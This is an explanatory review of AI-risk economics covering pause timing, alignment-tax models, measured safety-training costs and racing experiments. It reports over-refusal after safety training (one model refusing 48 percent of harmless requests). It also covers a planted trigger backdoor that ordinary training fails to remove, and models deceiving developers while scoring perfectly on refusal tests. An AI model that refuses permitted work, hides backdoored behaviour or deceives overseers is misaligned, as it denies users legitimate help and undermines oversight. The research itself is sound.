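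Gan credits this condition to Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He also takes from Bostrom the idea that a later pause can be worth more than an early one, because stronger models can make safety research more productive.

On the first day of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.00235, so a month of waiting removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. As capability grows, w rises and A shrinks. From month 15.9, waiting adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the lab moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and waiting reduces hazard until month 16.7. If it uses both its capability and safety compute to serve customers instead, waiting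 stops reducing hazard at month 14.8.

The formula assumes that the lab resumes at its old speed, but a lab whose compute has kept growing can go faster. Even if the lab learns nothing from safety research, a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, whereas the formula implies that every such pause adds risk. The risk falls because the lab later spends less time at each dangerous level. Starting the same pause after month 12.8 raises the risk.

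Rushing reduces risk only on the assumption that step hazard per unit of capability doesn't increase with speed. If it does, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cases with ζ above 1, rushing could add risk instead. Bostrom lists a compute overhang, where unused compute builds up during a pause, as one way a pause can backfire. Slowing down throughout the period raises risk if the lab learns nothing from safety research, because the lab spends longer at dangerous levels. In that case, Gan finds that minimum compute shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and a lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points.

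### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for delay

Gan imagines a regulator who promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator has to choose the rules without knowing how productive safety research is.

A lab cannot keep both promises under any rule if its safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value (the value that gives 8.3 percent a month). Without protection, the final model's state hazard is 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, a lab that does only safety research needs 2.9 months per halving, or 17.2 months in all. The deadline allows 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay), and 17.2/30 is 0.57.

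Even 0.57 is optimistic because it leaves no compute for building the final model. Gan finds that a policy called "learn-then-replay" does work. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it, and the other 87.5 percent can stay in safety research.

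Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would work.

Customers get nothing until month 30. The loss is still only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because most of that value comes late, when models are better and compute is far larger. Over two years the loss is 100 percent. Gan also considers gentler versions:

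| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it works | Risk at fitted productivity | Loss over five years | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to a 5 percent safety share | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40 percent into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

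A regulator who could rule out low productivity would therefore save customers a lot. The policy in the second row exceeds the ceiling when productivity is at its fitted value, even though its total risk is only 9 percent.

The ceiling alone is a weak guarantee. A hazard held at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay leaves little risk because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end. A cap on the cumulative hazard would limit the risk directly.

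The one-year deadline represents the time before a foreign rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, and thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, but 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress. A slower leader gives its followers less to copy, so catching up may take longer than a year. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months of research. If the deadline were two years, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to 17.2/42, or 0.41.

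### Who should give up compute for safety

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares how each choice affects customers. Taking compute from customers makes their current services worse but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models.

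Customers may also wait longer for compute. In this model, the lab no longer needs compute for capability research once the takeoff period ends, and might give it to customers. Customers lose a lot from the delay if they could use that compute at once, and little if they couldn't, for instance because the lab built the hardware for training. With Gan's baseline numbers, taking compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research if customers would get more than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. Below that share, taking it from capability research causes the smaller loss.

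Suppose customers accept losing 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff period, roughly two months' worth. If the lab spends the freed compute on safety, mostly early on, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. A starting risk of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. Also cutting capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point for the same loss of services. The result is useful to a government that refuses any delay, but a 51 percent risk is far higher than the risk that remains under learn-then-replay.

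The balance shifts towards cutting capability research as the permitted loss grows, because each further cut hurts customers more. It also shifts that way if capability research starts with a larger share of compute, because a given cut then causes less delay. Above a share of about 64 percent, cutting capability research becomes the better choice. Gan cites one lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. On those figures, the compute should come from capability research even if customers could use all the compute that the research later frees.

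### When later research teaches more

In these models, the rate of safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. A lab that keeps 5 percent of its compute in safety research has eight times as much safety compute after 18 months, yet it learns about safety no faster than it did at the start. Capability research does speed up as compute grows, so the assumption puts safety research at a disadvantage. The assumption is also one reason Gan finds it best to spend safety compute early.

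A rough calculation, not Gan's, shows how much this matters. Suppose the part of safety learning that needs dedicated compute grows with the square root of that compute, and his other numbers stay the same. A lab that does only safety research would then learn at 2.7 times the usual first-day rate at the start and 5.0 times that rate a year later. The time needed to satisfy the ceiling would fall from 17.2 to about 12.5 months, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.24. Two regulators could therefore agree on how productive safety research is today and still disagree about whether both promises can be kept. The case for dedicating compute to safety early would also be weaker, because the same share would produce more learning later.

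Better models may also make safety research more productive. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause during which capability compute goes to safety research. He also considers the case where knowledge gained from weak models only partly applies to strong ones. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every row of this table.

| Productivity at the end of the period | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
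|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripled research productivity alone doesn't justify waiting, partly because capability rises so slowly at first that research is only about 1.7 times as productive after 15 months. Waiting helps noticeably only when early knowledge also loses much of its value, and even then starting at once is only three points worse. In this scenario, a government unsure when to pause therefore loses little by pausing early.

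A ceiling on the hazard can force the pause to come later. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, about three times the main one, the pause in the last row of the table keeps both promises only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the lab pauses earlier, it learns too little that still works on the final models, and if it pauses later, it has already broken the ceiling. This window of about ten weeks comes just as progress becomes very fast, and Soares doubts that developers would stop at such a moment. At the main ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works for this kind of pause.

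Learn-then-replay is hurt more than the table suggests, because it does much of its learning on the weakest model. If half of early knowledge stops working, the fitted productivity is too low for it to keep both promises. The result that 0.69 is enough therefore holds only if studying today's models protects people from much stronger ones.

### Competing labs and competing countries

The lab in these scenarios follows whatever rule the regulator sets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast three labs would go if each chose for itself. Each lab decides what share of its compute to put into capability research. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

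Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk. The common rule that is best for the three labs together would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. By the paper's formula for arrival dates, this would require cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to about 0.06 percent.

Labs race for two main reasons in this model. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and each lab counts only its own part of the extra danger it creates for everyone. Removing the contest for the prize first would eliminate over 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after labs already took the full danger into account would eliminate less. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference. These figures are not evidence that real labs race for the prize,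 because Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to race at the assumed speed.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab, because its rivals slow down only partly. Without a speed limit, requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety would lower the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't restrict how fast they develop AI.

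Agreements between countries face the additional problem of growing compute. The AI Futures Project worries that chips idled by a treaty would make for an extremely rapid takeoff as soon as the treaty lapsed. The formulas in Gan's first paper show how fast. Suppose a country pauses at the start of the takeoff period, keeps adding chips, and then resumes with half of its compute in capability research:

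| Length of the pause | Time from resuming to expert-level AI |
|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months |

The longer such an agreement holds, the less time one side has to notice and respond if the other breaks it. Inspectors who monitor only research would miss this growing danger. An agreement meant to last for years would also have to limit the growth of compute, or at least make it hard to switch compute quickly from serving customers to training new models.

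### Where the numbers come from

Gan says his figures follow from other people's judgments. The 75 percent risk, the 18-month takeoff and the year of available delay come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk. In 2022 the group Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2025). These estimates are not directly comparable with the 75 percent, which applies only if a takeoff happens at full speed.

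Gan's thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same when he lowers the full-speed risk from 75 percent only because he lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 a month, the final model's unprotected hazard would be about four times the ceiling instead of 57 times, and the minimum productivity, by the same arithmetic as before, would be about 0.21. The model of competing labs is more sensitive to the full-speed risk. If that risk is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest makes labs choose the assumed racing speed, so Gan's explanation of the race can't be fitted to the researchers' medians.

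The productivity of safety research is the least well-supported number, because nobody has measured it in units of hazard. Gan derives it from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that a system of outside risk assessments with a government cap would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, and calculates that safety research would have to reduce later hazard by 8.3 percent a month to produce the same fall.

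The main result depends on this guess. If the group had expected the risk to fall only to 60 percent, the same calculation would give a productivity of about 3.6 percent a month, or 0.43 of the fitted value, and no rule could satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline.

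## The alignment tax as a proportional cost

Gan's hypothetical lab normally puts a tenth as much compute into safety research as into capability research. Its alignment tax, the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one of equal capability, is therefore 10 percent. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system destroys all its performance, people have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI.

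A ratio model implies a permanent alignment tax. If S and C are measured in spending, safety spending must grow in proportion to capability spending to keep the ratio constant.

### Performance, money and time

Yudkowsky (2017) put an early version of the idea in terms of time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner to build an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25 percent chance of success. Yudkowsky claims the careful project will normally need "at least 50% longer serial time", or two years longer if that is less. The two-year limit matters only if the reckless project takes more than four years.

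He argues mostly by analogy. NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, and engineers check a space probe unusually thoroughly because they can't correct it after launch. An aligned AI would likewise need extra components for monitoring, longer testing, and people to approve its major actions. The analogies make some delay plausible but don't establish a figure of 50 percent. The extra time also adds rather little safety, since the careful project could still fail almost three times out of four.

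Christiano popularised the term "alignment tax", and in 2019 he gave a talk at the EA Global conference on how alignment fits into the larger task of making AI go well. *Alignment Tax* credits him with distinguishing two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can accept it, or researchers can reduce it, for instance by advancing the algorithms that are easiest to align. The entry counts developer time, extra compute and lost performance, so the tax in this broad sense has no single unit.

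Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date.

| Version of the tax | What it covers | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's estimate | Extra development time for a careful project | Serial time |
| *Alignment Tax* | Any extra cost of alignment | Labour, compute or performance |
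| Leike's performance tax | What a model can no longer do as well after alignment | Benchmark score, or extra compute when the model runs |
| Leike's development tax | The effort of aligning a model | Labour, compute and payments to human raters |
| Leike's time-to-deployment tax | The wait between a pretrained model and an aligned one | Calendar time |

Leike prefers to convert lost performance into compute. Suppose an aligned model matches an unaligned one only if it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one. It then uses twice the compute, a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent. By his own definition it should be 30 percent, because only three of the four answers are extra.

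His example of a development tax is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He guesses that this work cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. It took about nine months, but by late 2022 the team could produce a fairly good model in three because it could reuse code and data.

### What a constant tax costs in time

None of the works discussed here contains the following derivation. Suppose each unit of capability spending needs t units of safety spending. Out of every 1 + t units, t go to safety, so the safety share of the total is

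t/(1 + t).

This share stays the same however large the developer becomes.

Now suppose that a developer reaches a milestone once its cumulative capability spending reaches M, and that its total cumulative spending grows exponentially at rate g. Without a tax, the total has to reach M. With a tax, it has to reach (1 + t) × M. Growing by that extra factor takes

delay = ln(1 + t)/g.

| Tax | Safety share of spending | Delay if spending doubles every 6 months | Delay if it doubles every 12 months |
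|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.8 months | 1.7 months |
| 25% | 20% | 1.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 100% | 50% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 300% | 75% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1,000% | 91% | 20.8 months | 41.5 months |

The delay is the same for every milestone. A developer with a 25 percent alignment tax stays 1.9 months behind where it would otherwise be. The delay is shorter when spending grows quickly.

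A leader can pay the tax and stay ahead only if its lead is longer than the delay, assuming that its rival pays no tax and that both increase spending at the same exponential rate, g. A lead of L months covers a tax of up to exp(gL) − 1. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, which would cover a tax of 59 to 152 percent if spending doubles every six months.

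The length of the delay depends heavily on whether the tax applies to spending or time. At that rate of growth, a 50 percent tax on spending delays a project by 3.5 months. Yudkowsky's 50 percent is a tax on time, so it adds a year if the reckless project takes two years. A tax on spending would have to be 300 percent to cause the same delay.

The formula assumes that the tax doesn't slow the growth of spending. If a safer product earns less and leaves the developer less to reinvest, the delay grows over time. For example, if the doubling time lengthens from 6 to 6.6 months, a milestone that needs 64 times today's spending arrives 3.6 months late, and one that needs 4,096 times arrives 7.2 months late.

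### A tax that changes with capability

The required tax may not be constant. Cotton-Barratt plots the cumulative safety spending that a technology requires against cumulative capability spending, on logarithmic axes. He calls the curve a safety tax function. A constant tax is a straight 45-degree line, because ten times the capability spending requires ten times the safety spending. If researchers solve the problem permanently, the curve goes flat. It can also climb steeply for a while and then level off, so the tax peaks temporarily.

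These invented numbers show required safety spending in each case, with the tax in brackets:

| Capability spending so far | Constant ratio | Problem solved once | Temporary peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 0.1 (1%) |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 100 (100%) |
| 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) | 150 (15%) |
| 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 20 (0.2%) | 500 (5%) |

In the case with a peak, the developer must spend about 100 on safety while it spends the first 90 on capability, but only 50 more on safety while it spends the next 900 on capability. Cotton-Barratt notes that if capability arrives in a sudden jump, almost all additional work may have to go to safety for a while.

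He thinks that whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax depends most on how high it peaks, then on how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and how high the tax remains in the long run. Safety spending that peaks at 0.1 percent of capability spending should be fairly easy to pay for, whereas a peak of 1,000 times capability spending would take very serious coordination. If spending doubles every six months, the delay formula gives about six hours for the 0.1 percent tax and about five years for the thousandfold tax.

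Cotton-Barratt expects the cost of safety for most dangerous technologies to peak at an intermediate stage of development. Weak versions need little protection, and mature versions require only safe operation because the safety research is finished. Versions in between require both the research and safe operation.

The required tax also depends on how much risk people accept, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk. If people understand a technology well, the curves lie close together, since making it safer mostly means adding redundancy. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

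He expects the risk from AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. In his view, systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build their own power base, and a lab that watches for sabotage has a large advantage over them. He expects moderately superintelligent systems to have worked out much of the theory of alignment by the time AI is far beyond human ability.

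The middle period is dangerous partly because AI may automate some kinds of research long before others. Capability research could be automated early because its results are easier to score. Researchers can use a benchmark to measure whether a new training method improved a model's performance, but it is much harder to test whether the method made a catastrophe less likely. Safety research may also need a kind of philosophical judgement that capability research does not.

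Suppose 10 units of capability research require 1 unit of safety research, and a unit of each costs the same, so the alignment tax is 10 percent. If AI then makes a dollar of capability research 20 times as productive but a dollar of safety research only 4 times as productive, the tax rises to 50 percent. If the multipliers are reversed, it falls to 2 percent.

Cotton-Barratt concedes that uneven automation could favour safety, and says he isn't very confident in the overall picture. The decline after the peak seems the more doubtful part. It relies on moderately superintelligent systems to do alignment research, and people can use that research only if they can trust those systems or check their work, which is the same problem they face at the peak. If he is right, governments need to prepare agreements to accept a high alignment tax before the peak period begins.

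### Measured losses from safety training

Most measurements are of Leike's performance tax, which researchers calculate as the drop in benchmark scores after safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this research to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022, OpenAI found that human-feedback training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some tests of question answering and translation. It removed most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training.

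Also in 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that training on human feedback reduced the capability of small models but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, according to Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). These early results suggested that the tax might disappear as models grew. But they came from models that answered without the long written reasoning that later systems produce.

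In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One version learned from short, fixed refusals and another from examples with long reasoning. They then measured accuracy on two mathematics tests and a test of graduate-level science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

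| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but they lowered its accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. The development tax was tiny by comparison, since each safety run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors.

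Losing capability didn't always make a model safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO, on the examples with long reasoning, it lost 8 points on the science test, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. A model derived from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A DeepSeek model had written those examples, so Huang and colleagues suspect training does less damage when the text resembles what a model would write itself.

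"Safety Tax" describes the trade-off between safety and reasoning as apparently unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But the safety training in the paper included no reasoning problems, and OpenAI had already found that mixing pretraining data into alignment training reduces the loss of capability.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, did mix the two. At each training step, they calculate how the model should change to become safer and how it should change to reason better. If the safety change would make reasoning worse, they remove the conflicting part. They tested three smaller models, all derived from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, programming and general knowledge:

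| Parameters | General score before and after | Safety score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 → 73.8 | 65.8 → 94.3 |

The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 reportedly dropped from 86.6 to 85.3 on a test of general knowledge, while its score for the safety of its reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0.

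Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the tax, but some losses don't show in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on one of the two programming tests. Before safety training, the model refused about 5 percent of harmless requests that look harmful. Afterwards it refused 48 percent, or 22 percent if the training included harmless examples. The safety scores in the table match those of the version that refused 48 percent, but the general score doesn't include these refusals as part of the tax.

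*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures this kind of loss by comparing a model's answers to harmless questions with those of an unaligned version. It compares them within each language, so that a model's existing weakness in a language doesn't count as a loss from alignment. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured refusals of questions about 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 percent of sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of harmless ones, a difference of 11.5 points. Across 17 models of known size, the difference did not reliably grow or shrink with size, and the training method mattered more.

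Losses can also vary greatly between tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer some answers about company filings over others. Developers also use this training method for safety, though Yuan did not. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting facts, 3.5 points at writing commands for a software tool, and 30 points at sorting questions into five categories, so the average loss of about 11 points is not close to the loss on any one task.

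Scoring can also make an alignment tax appear where there is none. Partway through training, Yuan's model scored only 61.6 percent on the extraction questions. Most of the apparent errors were differences in format, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". When Yuan allowed for these, the score was 98.8 percent.

Developers can also add alignment material earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that inserting synthetic alignment data into existing training mixes only marginally affects general capabilities. This approach also keeps the development tax low because it needs no new algorithm.

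### What a benchmark loss can show

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and reports that a slight loss remains even after mitigation. The gains in the larger Anthropic models, and in two of Sun and colleagues' four models, are evidence against the claim that a loss is inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

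A benchmark loss measures how much performance one method gave up to reach a particular level of safety, and a better method may give up less. Sun and colleagues compared an earlier method with their own on the same model with 7 billion parameters. The earlier method lowered general performance by 4.0 points and reached a safety score of 82.8, while theirs lowered it by 0.7 points and reached 92.8.

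These experiments mostly test whether a model helps people who make harmful requests, so they don't measure what preventing a catastrophe would require. A model that planned to deceive its developers could refuse every such request and get a perfect score. Preventing deception might require new research, constant monitoring or slower releases, none of which would show up in a benchmark score. A small measured tax is therefore weak evidence that safety as a whole will add little work or delay, and a large one may reflect only a crude training method.

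A loss of 30.9 benchmark points can't be used in the delay formula until someone works out how much compute or money would recover it. Leike's conversion uses the extra compute needed when a model runs, while Canale suggests using the amount of training compute that the lost capability is worth. Either conversion would make losses on different benchmarks easier to compare.

### Whether the cost is really proportional

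Canale offers a direct test of proportionality. He defines the alignment burden as the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and models it as

burden = a × N<sup>α</sup>,

where N stands for capability, for example the number of parameters. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the tax is proportional to N<sup>α−1</sup>. It falls as models grow if α is below 1, stays constant if α is 1, and rises if α is above 1.

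Canale reanalysed public data on small language models that classify text. The compute needed to keep the success rate of attacks below 10 percent grew as N<sup>0.60</sup>, where N is model size, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model 100 times as large would need about 16 times as much safety compute, so the tax would fall to about a sixth of its earlier level. The 10 percent target matters, because the study that supplied the data also found that attacks improve faster with scale than this defence does.

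He then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed, though the burden grew almost in proportion to size among the largest models. The exponent was 0.89 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify.

Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Trainers who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples. Without that knowledge, ordinary safety training failed at four of the five sizes. Of his experiments, this one is closest to the problem of catastrophe, because how hard a hidden fault is to remove depends on whether anybody has found it.

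Measurements on small models may also miss a tax that rises later. Canale proves that if the total burden is a sum of parts that grow at different rates, fits to small models underestimate how fast it eventually grows. Suppose addressing one kind of risk takes 10 percent of the budget today and that burden grows with an exponent of 0.5, while another kind takes 0.1 percent and grows with an exponent of 1.2. When models are 1,000 times as large, the total tax falls from 10.1 to 0.7 percent. When they are a million times as large, it is back up to 1.6 percent and still growing.

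Some safety work pays for itself, so the tax is smaller than the safety budget. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Suppose a developer spends 25 on safety for every 100 on capability, but would have spent 20 of that anyway to please its customers. If spending doubles every six months, safety then delays its milestones by about 11 days instead of 1.9 months. But customers won't necessarily pay for the remaining 5, which may include most of the work to prevent catastrophe. They may even prefer less safety. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the rivals, although Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

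Other costs are fixed. According to Leike, most of the work on InstructGPT would have taken about the same effort for a model ten times as large. An alignment cost of 10 percent would then fall to 1 percent for a model that cost ten times as much to develop. In practice, companies put more effort into aligning larger models because more money is at stake. Leike also expects current methods to stop working once people can't easily judge a model's answers, so each generation of models may bring new costs.

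AI systems may do much of the alignment research, and Leike thinks they could tolerate a heavy performance tax because they wouldn't have to compete for customers. Suppose the alignment research for a new model would take 1 percent of the model's development cost if an unaligned system did it. If an aligned system needs 1,000 percent more compute for the same work, the research still takes only 11 percent. Under the delay formula, that means a delay of about 27 days, compared with almost 21 months for a 1,000 percent tax on all capability spending. The calculation fails if the performance tax rises sharply from one generation to the next, because the costs then compound. If a single solution would work for all later systems, the main concern is whether people can raise enough money to find it in time.

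Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his measure of safety spending combines one-off research with the cost of running each system safely. Only the second grows as AI spreads. Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to invent and its monitoring adds 5 percent to running costs. A company that spends $200 million a year running its models would pay $10 million a year for monitoring, and one that spends $20 billion would pay $1 billion.

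Research and monitoring costs also affect competition differently. If the inventor publishes the method, rivals can use it without paying for the research, but each company must still pay for its own monitoring. A company that skips monitoring can charge less, and Leike thinks that even a 10 percent difference in cost could lose a developer many customers. Public funding could cover the research once for everyone, but preventing companies from skipping monitoring would require a rule that binds each company for as long as it runs its models.

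## Behavioural experiments on racing

Whether a company would skip safety work to get ahead of a rival depends partly on how people behave under competition. Race models assume that developers calculate their best move. Two studies from 2026 put players in a race and recorded their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the paid-research website Prolific, of whom 340 finished. Each played one race against an anonymous opponent, with both playing companies competing for "technological supremacy". The session took about 20 minutes and paid a fixed £2 plus up to £5 more, depending on the race and a short gambling task.

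### The rules of the race

In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move, which adds 1 step of progress, and an unsafe move, which adds 1.5. They then see each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

The players also earn a small amount each round. They divide 4 units of money in proportion to their speed, and a safe player pays 1 unit for precautions. Two safe players therefore earn 1 each, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.

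The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ends, the player with more progress wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.

A winner or tied player may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who made two unsafe moves out of five in the 60 percent group would face a 24 percent risk. The loser faces no such risk and keeps their earnings from each round.

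The game comes from a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*.

### When an unsafe move pays

These payoffs are for a race that ends after five rounds, with a maximum risk of 60 percent. Where both players move unsafely in only some rounds, they do so in different rounds.

| Your unsafe moves | Rival's unsafe moves | Progress, you and rival | Earnings without a setback | Your risk | Expected earnings |
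|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 55 | 0% | 55 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.5 and 5 | 106.4 | 12% | 93.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 and 5 | 107.8 | 24% | 81.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.5 and 5 | 112 | 60% | 44.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 and 5.5 | 4.6 | 0% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 and 5.5 | 107.4 | 24% | 81.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 and 7.5 | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 60 | 60% | 24 |

An unsafe move raises expected earnings mainly when it changes who wins. Against a safe rival, one unsafe move turns a tie into a win and raises expected earnings from 55 to 93.6. A second unsafe move lowers expected earnings to 81.9, because it adds only 1.4 units of earnings but 12 percentage points of risk. A player half a step behind gains much more from unsafe moves. Staying safe earns 4.6, while two unsafe moves earn 81.6 on average if the rival makes no more unsafe moves.

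If the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player whose rival always plays unsafe can earn more by losing the race. Matching the rival is worth only 6 units. A player who starts safe and then plays unsafe finishes half a step behind, but faces no setback and keeps 8.6 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Always playing safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can make one unsafe move and win with almost no risk. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, both players race in equilibrium. At 90 percent, both start safe and copy each other, so they stay safe.

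*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also presents an evolutionary model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. The model's main version predicts that 99 percent of moves will be unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent.

### What people did

People reacted far less to the risk than the model predicted. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring their model closer to the data only by greatly weakening the advantage it gives to strategies that earn more.

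Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the difference was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations. They added the 10 percent group after seeing these results, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Part of that difference may reflect nationality, since South Africans made up 69 percent of the added group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and allowed for the dependence between paired players.

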